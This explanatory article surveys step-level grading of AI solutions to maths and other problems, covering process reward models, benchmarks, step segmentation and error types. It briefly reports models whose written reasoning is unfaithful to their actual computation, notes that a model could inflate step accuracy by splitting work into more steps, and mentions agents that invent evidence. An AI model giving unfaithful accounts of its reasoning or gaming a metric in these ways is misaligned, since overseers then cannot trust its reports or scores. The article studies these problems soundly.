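# Step-Level Grading of AI Model Solutions by Humans and Process Reward Models

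## What step-level grading is and why a correct final answer is not enough

Step-level grading is a way to evaluate the written solutions that AI language models produce, most often to mathematics problems. A person or another model judges each step of a solution separately instead of checking only the final answer. Researchers use the resulting labels to train models and to test how well automated graders find mistakes. Some also use the labels to calculate scores on benchmarks, which are shared problem sets that developers use to compare their systems.

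In one example from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and makes three outings a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one model's solution. Its first line correctly multiplies 3 outings by 2 masks to get 6 masks a day. The second line has errors in its wording (Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and "there are 2 days in ..."), but it still reaches the correct final answer, 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

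| Line of the solution | Answer checking | Step checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | no label | correct |
| "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | no label | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The last row is marked incorrect even though 12 is the right number, because Uesato and colleagues labelled a step correct only if everything up to and including that step was correct. After one major mistake, every later step is therefore labelled incorrect.

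This is a mild case, since the arithmetic is correct and a forgiving teacher might treat "2 days in a day" as a slip of the pen. The researchers describe the example as "lemon-picked", meaning they chose it because it was bad. Still, the solution contains a false statement that checking only the final answer cannot detect. A solution with a correct final answer and at least one wrong step is a flawed correct answer. Other names in the literature are trace error, process error and false positive.

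### Outcome grading and process grading

Outcome grading checks only the result. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* how, in mathematics and programming, a rule-based procedure typically compares the model's output with a stored answer or runs it against a set of tests. Nobody has to read the response. This is especially easy with GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number and a program only needs to compare two strings of digits.

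Process grading labels each step, usually as "correct" or "incorrect" and in some schemes as "neutral". Many schemes require only a first-error label, which gives the position of the earliest wrong step or indicates that there is none.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares outcome grading with process grading. If the whole solution is sound, both give the same information. If the solution fails, outcome grading shows that something went wrong, and process grading also shows where. The two verdicts contradict each other when a solution reaches the correct answer through flawed steps. The reverse, a wrong answer after faultless steps, should not occur, and when it appears to, the likely explanation is a missed error or a mistake in the answer key.

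Uesato and colleagues give a practical reason for separately counting correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. A tutoring service can easily discard solutions that end in the wrong answer, but it has no equally easy way to discard bad explanations that end in the right one, so students see those explanations.

Process grading, however, requires the grader to understand the work. The same researchers give the example of computer chip design, where a program can score a layout by its power consumption and area, but grading the individual design decisions would take detailed expert knowledge. They conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits most others.

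### What a benchmark score stands for

Whether answer checking is enough depends on what people want to conclude from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and described each in terms of a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else.

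The score only measures how often the final answers matched the reference answers, but readers usually want to infer more from it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the common assumption that a model that does well on a mathematics benchmark has a general ability to reason mathematically. This assumption requires construct validity, the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

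A right answer supports the larger claim only if reasoning produced it, and there are other ways to reach one. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but will probably get the next fraction wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning from two other ways a language model can reach an answer. One is memorisation, where the model reproduces text it has seen, and the other is what the paper calls comprehension, where learned associations are enough to pick out the answer. In the paper's thought experiment about GSM8K, a model that has seen three problems of this type may have to work out the fourth, whereas a model that has seen ten thousand can perhaps complete the next one from learned patterns. If both answer correctly, they get the same exact-match score.

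Designers of tests for people have long had the same worry. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace its formal recognition to the 1999 edition of the American standards for educational and psychological testing. Those standards call for evidence about what test takers do when they respond, partly because people may solve an item in a way its designers didn't intend. Such evidence is rare even for human tests; Padilla and Benítez found only 63 papers in their literature search. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the idea to language models. For a model, response-process evidence has to show that the mechanisms behind its outputs match the processes assumed in interpreting its score.

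A correct answer reached through flawed reasoning earns the same point as one reached through sound reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can reason through the problem. Step labels supply some of the missing evidence. A related gap appears when models judge proofs instead of writing them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models do very well when they only guess whether a proof is correct, and significantly worse when they must justify the verdict in detail.

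Answer checking can still be valid for narrower claims. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They object to treating results on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". The steps matter most for these broader claims.

### The written text and the computation behind it

Step-level grading judges the written solution, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues made this point about their own labels, noting that most of the computation takes place in the neural network's activations and that the written steps may not represent it. In the face-mask solution, the network may have multiplied 3 by 2 by 2 correctly and then described the last factor badly, or it may have matched a familiar pattern of numbers, and a grader cannot tell which from the text.

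Nwadike and colleagues distinguish between valid and faithful reasoning. Written reasoning is valid when each step is correct by the rules of the subject and the steps fit with one another and with the conclusion. It is faithful when it reflects what the model relied on to produce the answer. Step grading measures validity. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to run an experiment, changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. In some of these experiments, including work they cite by Lanham and colleagues (2023), answers could stay the same after substantial edits to the stated reasoning, including inserted errors.

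Researchers differ on how damaging this is. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) describes a gap between the ambition to evaluate processes and the methods available to do it. Nwadike and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that faithfulness should be measured and improved, and that imperfect faithfulness is no reason to give up on written reasoning, particularly since outside researchers often can't access a frontier model's internals. Their position seems right for grading the solution itself, because a student or mathematician who relies on a derivation needs its steps to be true, whatever happened inside the network. Claims about how the model thinks, however, require more evidence than step labels.

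A further distinction matters for newer systems. Reasoning models produce a long working text, the reasoning trace, before they write the solution that they submit. The trace contains dead ends and corrections, so a wrong statement in it may be one that the model later withdrew. A wrong step in the submitted solution has no such excuse. (In 2022 the phrase "reasoning trace" still meant the solution itself.)

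### Origins in 2022 and 2023

The face-mask example comes from a study at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which was the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task. Among other variants, Uesato and colleagues trained one model using only the correctness of its final answers and another to imitate complete human-written solutions. The first gave wrong final answers 23.5% of the time and the second 22.3%, so checking only the final answers would have shown little difference between them. But among solutions with correct answers, human graders found flawed steps in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These estimates of flawed steps are noisy. Depending on whether one grader or both had to see an error, they range from 7.9% to 31.7% for the first model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the second, so the ranges overlap.

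In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a harder set of mathematics problems, MATH, and far more labels. They released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 model solutions. They found that a grader trained on step labels was clearly better at picking out good solutions than one trained on final answers. Using the step-trained grader, their system solved 78.2% of a representative sample of test problems. That figure is itself an outcome score, because a program marked the chosen solutions right or wrong by checking their final answers. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check misgrades solutions that reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning.

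### Automated graders

People are slow and expensive graders, so most step-level work relies on models to do some of the grading.

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. A perfect ORM would give the face-mask solution a high score, because 12 is the right answer. But Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than computing the answer, and they caution that this may not hold for other kinds of problems.

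A process reward model (PRM) outputs a score for each step, without an explanation. On the face-mask solution, a good PRM would return a high score after the first line and a low one after the second.

A critic model is a general language model that a user has prompted, or developers have trained, to examine a solution and explain its errors in words. A good critic would write that a day does not contain two days. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both PRMs and critic models on finding the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions that human experts had labelled.

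### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Work on step labels often uses two statistics that both correct for the fact that a grader can look good by giving the most common verdict most of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders label the same 100 steps, and each marks 90 correct and 10 incorrect. They both accept 83 steps and both reject 3, so they agree on 86%. If each had assigned 90 correct and 10 incorrect labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The raw percentage is high mostly because both graders accept most steps, but they agreed on only 3 of the 10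 steps that each rejected.

Balanced F1 measures one grader against labels that researchers treat as correct. It is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on correct items, *a*, and its accuracy on incorrect items, *b*:

balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are sound and 20 contain an error. A grader passes 72 of the sound ones (*a* = 0.9), finds the error in 12 of the flawed ones (*b* = 0.6), and passes the other 8, which are false acceptances. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72. A grader that passed everything would be right about 80 of the 100 solutions but would have a balanced F1 of zero, because *b* would be 0.

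Zheng and colleagues call this measure "F1", so it can be confused with the ordinary F1 score used in, for example, *CriticBench* (2024). Ordinary F1 combines precision, the share of the grader's rejections that are justified, with recall, the share of flawed solutions that it rejects. The grader above rejects 20 solutions, 12 of them correctly, so its precision and recall are both 0.6 and its ordinary F1 is 0.60. If flawed solutions became rarer in the test set, false alarms would make up a larger share of its rejections and ordinary F1 would fall, while balanced F1 would stay at 0.72.

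## Dividing a solution into steps

Any figure based on step labels depends on where one step ends and the next begins. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ways of dividing model output and found no consensus on what a reasoning step is. They chose to split at blank lines because most other researchers do. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), a PRM may penalise valid reasoning only because a step was split at an awkward point.

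The same solution can be divided into steps in different ways. Suppose a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The solution calls the numerator *x*, writes the denominator as 3*x* − 7, sets *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, cross-multiplies to get 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), expands this to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, and concludes that *x* = 14. This could count as six steps, three (set up, solve, answer), or one.

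### Line breaks

The problem comes from Lightman and colleagues, who avoided the question by training their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. They gave the model a few examples of the layout, had it solve MATH training problems, and fine-tuned it on the solutions with correct final answers. The training was meant to teach only the format. A program could then split the text at line breaks. This method works only for a model trained in the same way, and some of the steps contain very little. For example, the line that names the numerator *x* gets its own label, although it could hardly be wrong.

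For other models, the usual rule is to cut the unchanged text at double line breaks, which appear as blank lines, so that each paragraph becomes a step. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails on a solution by a small Qwen model. The model put blank lines around its equations, so one "step" was only a phrase announcing the second term, which gave a grader nothing to check, and the next was the equation itself. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where a blank line can fall in the middle of a step, including program code, algebra that runs over several lines and lists of cases. It therefore cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

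The opposite failure occurs when a model uses few blank lines. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a reproduction of an earlier experiment, prompted models to put each step on its own line but split their text at blank lines. If a model followed the instruction literally, its whole solution was treated as a single step. Exclusion rates ranged from 0.0% to 14.0% across the four models, so their results did not cover comparable material.

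Zheng and colleagues had to deal with both failures in ProcessBench because its solutions came from twelve models with different writing habits. They replaced every line break with a space and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert double line breaks between logically complete steps without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They removed any solution whose final answer had changed, but this check would miss changes to intermediate lines that didn't affect the final answer. After reformatting, solutions averaged between 5 and 9 steps, depending on problem difficulty.

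Later methods are stricter about preserving the original wording. Xiong and colleagues had a model mark up each solution eight times and kept only the versions that reproduced the original exactly. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) prevents any alteration by having a program supply the original text, while the model decides only whether to place a step marker at each candidate point.

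### Steps that the model marks itself

A simpler approach is to tell the model to number or tag its steps as it writes. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models of the time to solve olympiad problems and enclose each step of the proof in tags. The text then needs no separate division or editing afterwards, but the model decides how much to put in each step. Pandit and colleagues discarded responses with a few long, dense steps, as well as garbled output. Three models answering 80 problems would give 240 solutions, and 200 remained.

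Weaker models may not follow the instruction. *PRPO* (2026) reports that explicit "Step" markers generalise poorly to models not trained to use them, and *PDCR* (2026) notes that enforcing such a format takes another round of fine-tuning. Both *PRPO* and the earlier *AdaptiveStep* (2025) instead place boundaries where the model becomes less certain about what to write next. Belkhiter and colleagues object that such rules often cut between equations and require the model's internal probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

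### Sentences

Splitting a solution into sentences doesn't require the model to mark its steps. *PACR* (2025) uses a typical rule, starting a new step at a line break or after a full stop and a space, and joining any fragment shorter than five tokens (words or pieces of words) to the previous step. The resulting steps are small and fairly even in size. However, a single mathematical inference often takes several sentences, and a grader who sees "Since *n* is even" without the conclusion that follows has little to judge.

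*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) measured the trade-off on 100 reasoning traces. Its aim was to label each unit with the kind of thinking it contained, such as deduction or organising information. Cutting by sentence instead of paragraph raised the share of units containing only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, which meant 1.63 times as much annotation work. The researchers kept paragraphs as their unit. The comparison did not test whether sentences would also have made judgements of correctness more reliable.

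### Segmentation by purpose

Xiong and colleagues define a step by what it does. Their three rules are:

1. **Unified purpose.** A step has one objective, such as setting up an equation or carrying out a self-contained calculation.
2. **Logical cohesion.** Its lines form an unbroken line of reasoning.
3. **Clear transition.** A new step begins when the work enters a new phase, for example when it moves from solving for a variable to checking the answer.

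Under these rules, the fraction solution would probably have two or three steps. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, used the rules to split correct solutions by smaller Qwen models into steps. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller models on the results so that they would mark their own steps while writing. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller of two models and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger. Their accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems hardly changed.

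Dividing a solution by purpose is difficult because it requires judgement. One reader may treat simplifying an equation as part of solving it, while another may treat it as a separate phase. Wang and colleagues also warn that a language model may divide a long text differently each time it runs. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless relies on a "segmentation judge" to divide models' written reasoning before a second judge examines it.

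### Premises, explanation and conclusion

The most detailed scheme, from *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), requires the model to write every step in three parts. The context contains the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses. The explanation states background knowledge that would otherwise remain implicit, such as the fact that a father is a parent. The conclusion is the new claim, which should follow from the other two parts by logic alone. In the fraction problem, the step to 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) would have the previous equation as its context and the rule for cross-multiplication as its explanation.

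This form suits the logic solver that Hu and colleagues use to check each step, because it states every assumption. It also depends heavily on the model following the format. On QASC, a set of science questions, one small model (Qwen2.5-7B) gave answers without reasoning steps. The system had no steps to check, so the model scored zero on a measure that combines correct answers with verified steps, even where its answers were right.

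Agents, which are models that act by calling tools, leave a more structured record because their logs mark where each tool call begins and ends. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) converts six log formats into ordered, nested lists of steps. Someone still has to decide whether to label the call, the task it belongs to, or both.

### Long reasoning traces

The methods so far assume that each step builds on those before it. A reasoning trace often breaks this assumption. A model working on the fraction problem might guess that *x* = 7, find that this gives 7/14 instead of 2/5, write "Wait" and start again. The steps after "Wait" depend on the original problem and not on the failed guess. A grader who reads the trace as a single chain could count the guess as an error in the final derivation. (How to label a step that the model later corrects is a question for the next section.)

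Traces are also very long. Belkhiter and colleagues split the traces of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at blank lines and counted an average of 14 steps on GSM8K problems, 95 on MATH and 469 on AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Many steps add little. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), annotators examined another small model's traces for AIME problems and classed 48.8% of the steps as repetitive, because later steps expressed the same content better, and 24.1% as irrelevant.

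One response is to cut where the wording signals a change of direction. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore", with rules for merging short pieces. "Therefore", for instance, stays with the text it concludes. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests a similar rule on 545 traces from difficult science questions. It found that 91.5% of the rule's units matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini and 8.4% were too large. Because the reference segmentation also came from a model, these figures measure only agreement between two methods. Each model also needs its own list of cue phrases.

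Another response is to group small steps into larger sections. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* to build DeltaBench, a test of error-finding in long traces. They first cut each trace into steps at blank lines. GPT-4 then grouped the steps into sections, each an independent sub-task, by identifying the first and last step of each, and wrote a short summary of every section. The traces had 16 sections on average, few enough for people to label one by one. The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and found that about 68% of the models' attempts to re-examine their work did not help them reach the right answer.

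*OPV* (Wu, Kong et al., 2025) goes further and rewrites the trace before anyone checks it. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, condenses the trace into a numbered list of the steps that contribute to the final answer, leaving out trial and error, repeated calculations and assumptions later overturned in the trace. In the fraction example, it would leave out the failed guess of 7. An automated verifier or human experts then look for the first error in the list.

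This makes checking much easier, but the labels now apply to a text that the original model did not write. Wu and colleagues call the summary a faithful proxy for the reasoning, but the summarising model could conceal a flaw in the trace by leaving out a faulty step that the answer relied on or by supplying a justification that the trace lacked.

### How step size changes the score

The simplest score based on step labels is step accuracy, the share of a solution's steps that are correct. Suppose a solution contains one arithmetic error, and a grader marks only the step containing it as incorrect. The table shows the step accuracy when the same text is divided into steps in two ways.

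| Number of steps | Correct steps | Step accuracy | Verdict if every step must be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75% | fail |
| 12 | 11 | 92% | fail |

The finer division raises the score by 17 points, although the mathematics is the same. A model could therefore raise its step accuracy just by spreading routine algebra over more lines. Both versions receive the same verdict under the stricter rule, provided that the grader finds the slip in each.

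The share of steps that are correct can differ greatly from the share of solutions that are correct throughout. Pandit and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the most steps of their three models, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Smaller steps can also lower a score. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that their PRM assigns to its steps. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a solution divided into four steps scores 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, and the same solution divided into twelve steps scores 0.98¹², or about 0.78. The finer division lowers the score unless the PRM assigns sufficiently higher probabilities to the smaller steps.

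Comparing graders therefore requires fixed step boundaries. Wang and colleagues had their own segmentation rule but kept the benchmarks' step divisions when scoring their system. *ToolPRM* (2025) compares reward models that judge function calls in units of different sizes. Their step accuracies are not directly comparable, so the paper also measures whether each model judged the entire sequence correctly.

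### Effects on graders and annotators

Few studies directly test ways of dividing a solution into steps. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies splitting at paragraph breaks mainly by how widely this is done, and acknowledges that empirical validation is limited.

In the clearest test, Xiong and colleagues trained graders on solutions divided either at blank lines or by purpose, then tested them on ProcessBench. With reinforcement learning, where a grader earns a reward for each verdict that matches the training label, division by purpose raised the average balanced F1 from 32.4 to 36.1 under one labelling rule and from 31.0 to 36.2 under another. For simpler classifiers trained directly on the labels, the change was at most 0.3 points. Division by purpose also produced 37% fewer training steps, so fewer labels were needed. These results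 come from one small model and show only the effect of dividing the training solutions differently, because every grader was tested on the same ProcessBench steps.

Smaller steps are sometimes better. In *ToolPRM*, reward models trained on finer units were more accurate, including on the measure of the entire sequence. This is probably because a function call has a fixed structure, so even a small piece of it is complete enough to judge, unlike half a sentence of algebra.

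Step boundaries also affect how precisely a grader can locate an error. Without reference answers, the verifier built by Wu and colleagues was correct on 80.9% of ProcessBench solutions when it had to name the exact step, and on 88.1% when an adjacent step also counted. Some of the answers that were off by one step may be the verifier's mistakes, and others may occur because the error spans two steps.

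There is even less evidence on human annotators. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled the same traces, but one of the researchers had already divided the text into steps. The agreement figures therefore measure whether people choose the same labels, not whether they would choose the same steps. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) does test boundaries, using the work of a software agent that declared where each phase of its task began. One of the researchers, who did not know the code well, tried to find these points from the agent's commands and their outputs. The researcher placed 62 marks and came within one step of 24 of the 40 boundaries, about twice as many as random placement would have matched. The paper treats this result as a minimum that an expert should exceed.

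## Deciding what counts as a wrong step

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model solved it in five steps, which the benchmark numbers from 0:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
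- Step 4: Therefore *n* = 28.

The correct answer is 152. The experts who labelled the solution put the first error at step 2, where the identity is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The kind of error is harder to determine, as is whether step 3 is also wrong. Step 3 states a true fact about cosine but applies it to an angle that the model should never have reached. Labelling schemes differ on both questions.

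### Types of mathematical error

Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators to look for four kinds of error. The examples of the first three come from the earlier fraction problem, in which *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. A mathematical error is a wrong calculation, algebraic manipulation or use of a formula, such as expanding 2(3*x* − 7) to 6*x* − 7. A logical error is an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption, such as concluding that the numerator is 2 because the fraction equals 2/5. A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the mathematics or of the problem, such as writing "7 less than three times the numerator" as 7 − 3*x*. A completeness error is a missing condition or justification that affects the solution's validity, such as solving *x*² = 5*x* by dividing both sides by *x*, which misses the solution *x* = 0.

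The list is not exhaustive, and Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to use their own expertise as well. They did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, citing "the intractability of intentional categorization". In the cosine solution, for example, two annotators could agree completely about what went wrong in step 2 and still choose different categories. The step contains a wrong formula, which is a mathematical error, and it reflects a misunderstanding of how cosine is symmetric, which is a conceptual error. The deduction is also invalid, because the model presents the formula as a consequence of cosine's symmetry about 180°, which actually gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ).

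In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having GPT-4o insert errors of a type chosen in advance into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. Their nine error types fall into three groups.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | The solution calculates 1.50/1200 a second time |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | It assumes that *x*³ − 2*x* + 1 = 2 in order to "verify" the same equation |
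| Soundness | Empirical soundness | It adds a 10% transaction fee that is not in the problem |
| Soundness | Step consistency | It replaces *x*² with *x* − 1 after establishing that *x*² = *x* + 1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | It replaces *x*³ with the cube root of *x* |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | It confidently "corrects" a right result of 1,250 to 12,500 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | It accepts *x* = −2 as a solution of (√(*x* − 3))² = 5, although *x* − 3 cannot be negative |
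| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | It applies the mean value theorem to a function with three components, where the theorem can fail |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None: the test consists of different correct solutions to one problem |

The names describe the ability a grader needs rather than the flaw. "Confidence invariance", for instance, means that a grader should reject a false statement however confidently the model makes it. The 165 test cases of the last type contain no wrong steps and measure whether a grader accepts more than one valid method.

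The categories overlap even when errors are created to fit them. Song and colleagues define domain errors and overconfident statements as special cases of contradicting an established fact. The false cosine identity contradicts an established fact, but it could equally be a domain error, because the corresponding identity is true for sine. Circular logic also fits poorly in the simplicity group, because deleting a redundant step does no harm, whereas the circular example in the table contains no real derivation.

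Five volunteers checked a tenth of the test cases and approved over 92% of the modifications. To be approved, a modified solution had to look plausible, be wrong, and match its intended type. The volunteers knew that type in advance, so the figure does not measure how often people would choose the same type independently. Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

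*Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses nine error types, for reasoning that combines text with other kinds of input. It contains 8,163 test cases made from 907 queries, with one case per error type for each query.

### Errors in other subjects

Outside mathematics, a grader often has to check a step against something other than the steps before it. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers science and logic, and separates two kinds of false statement. A factual error contradicts the problem, such as a step that places John in London when the problem states that he lives in New York. A knowledge-based error brings in something false from outside the problem, such as a wrong boiling point. A grader can find a factual error by rereading the problem, but needs to know the subject to find a knowledge-based error.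 The other categories are computational errors, logical errors and "others".

The mix of error types varies greatly by subject. Computational errors make up 46.5% of the errors in chemistry, and knowledge-based errors make up 43.5% of those in biology. Logical errors make up between 80.7% and 94.5% of the errors in each of the five kinds of logical reasoning tested, partly because the source of the deductive reasoning problems deliberately excludes problems that need outside knowledge. In biology, 19.9% of errors fell into "others", which suggests that the four named categories do not suit that subject well.

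Audio questions require another set of categories, because a model can reason perfectly from a sound it misheard. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, distinguish six types:

- existence errors, such as reporting a dog's bark that is not in the recording
- semantic errors, such as hearing "fifty" for "fifteen"
- temporal errors, such as reversing the order of two sounds
- acoustic attribute errors, such as describing an angry voice as calm
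- cross-modal binding errors, such as attributing a remark to the wrong speaker
- reasoning errors, where the observations are mostly right but the inference is invalid

Existence errors are the most common, at 32.3% of wrong steps, while reasoning errors account for only 8.6%. A grader who read the text without hearing the recording would therefore be unlikely to find most of the mistakes. Zhao and colleagues also wrote rules for classifying errors that fit more than one type. For example, a step that subtracts two timestamps incorrectly counts as a temporal error, even though the mistake is arithmetic.

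The most direct figures on agreement about error types come from two people who independently reviewed 200 reasoning traces. They agreed on over 95% of error positions but only on over 85% of types. Both figures probably overstate the scheme's reliability, because the sample came from traces on which two language models had already agreed about every label. Even among these easier cases, people found it harder to name an error than to locate it.

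An agent's step can be wrong because of what it does. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as wrong if the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing its approach. In one example, an agent accepts a customer's claim without checking it with the available tool, which is a mistake even if the claim is true. A model can withdraw a false equation, but some agent errors, such as sending the wrong email, can't be undone.

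### Irrelevant, unhelpful and unexplained steps

A true statement can still be a poor step. In one PRMBench solution, where the task is to find a product of sines, GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for their sum. One step contains the correct formula, and a later step contains the correct remark that the detour does not help with the product. Song and colleagues label both steps incorrect. A grader that judged only whether each statement was true would accept both and lose marks.

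Some schemes use a third label, neutral, for steps that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Fan and colleagues label an agent's step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little. Steps labelled 0 include opening a valid web address that returns an error page, writing a plan that repeats what the agent has already written, and taking an action with an ambiguous result. They argue that an agent often cannot determine the limits of its environment in advance, so graders should not penalise it for trying things out.

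Pairs of experts, working independently, gave the same label to 89.1% of these steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. However, this result mostly reflects agreement about the two non-neutral labels, because neutral steps make up at most 10.2% of the steps in each of the benchmark's eight groups (successful and unsuccessful attempts from each of four task sources).

A middle value can have other meanings elsewhere. According to Song and colleagues, "neutral" in PRM training data often marks redundant steps. Their own prompt for critic models uses a score of 0 for a partly correct step, and Zhao and colleagues' prompt also allows 0 when the critic is unsure. If these labels were reduced to correct and incorrect, a redundant step would presumably become correct and a partly correct one incorrect, so the middle values cannot all be converted in the same way.

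Missing explanations cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a solution asserts without proof that the product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when all the numbers are equal. The claim is true, and under Zheng and colleagues' definition a missing justification is an error only if it affects the solution's validity, which leaves room for judgement. Pandit and colleagues are stricter. In their benchmark, a step that relies on this claim gets no credit unless the model has proved it or properly cited a known theorem. That standard is sensible for olympiad proofs, where examiners want to see the argument, but it would be harsh on a school problem that asks only for a number.

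A grader also has to accept valid methods that are unexpected. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the price of a pencil, given the total cost of three pencils and an eraser and of five pencils and an eraser. One solution subtracts the first equation from the second and stops. The other converts everything to cents first, takes longer to set up the equations, and checks the result by substitution. Both are correct, but a grader who compared them line by line with a single reference answer could easily reject the longer one.

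The pencil problem also shows that checking can be hard to distinguish from redundancy. Its final check counts as correct, but in another PRMBench problem, about exchanging Italian lire for dollars, a step that repeats a multiplication to "double-check" it counts as a redundancy error. The distinction is defensible because substituting an answer into the original equations can reveal a mistake in the method, while repeating the same multiplication can only reveal a slip in the arithmetic. But graders could not draw this distinction from a rule that simply required them to reject unnecessary steps.

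### Steps after an error

Suppose a model calculates *x* = 2 when it should be 3, and then applies valid algebra to the 2. Zheng and colleagues use this case to explain why they label only the first error. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct. Sun and colleagues stop at the first error for the same reason. Labelling only the first error is simpler but discards information, because a solution with one error gets the same label as a solution with that error and three unrelated ones after it.

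Pandit and colleagues label every step and mark it wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. They deliberately avoid "error carried forward" marking, in which a pupil who makes a slip and then works correctly from the wrong number loses marks only for the slip. They instead follow mathematics competitions, where only an entirely correct solution earns full points.

Pandit and colleagues' rule is still slightly milder than the one Uesato and colleagues applied to the face-mask problem, where every step after a major mistake is incorrect. If a proof establishes two independent lemmas and the first contains an error, the second can still count as correct. In Pandit and colleagues' data, 780 of 1,860 steps are incorrect, including steps that only inherited an earlier mistake.

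Zhao and colleagues judge later steps more locally. A step after an error is wrong if it introduces a new error, treats the earlier error as fact, or extends the faulty reasoning. It can be correct if it only restates or organises the reasoning so far. For example, if a model wrongly reports that a dog barked, a later step that uses the bark to choose an answer is wrong, and annotators record it as an existence error, like the original mistake. A later step that only lists the possible answers is correct.

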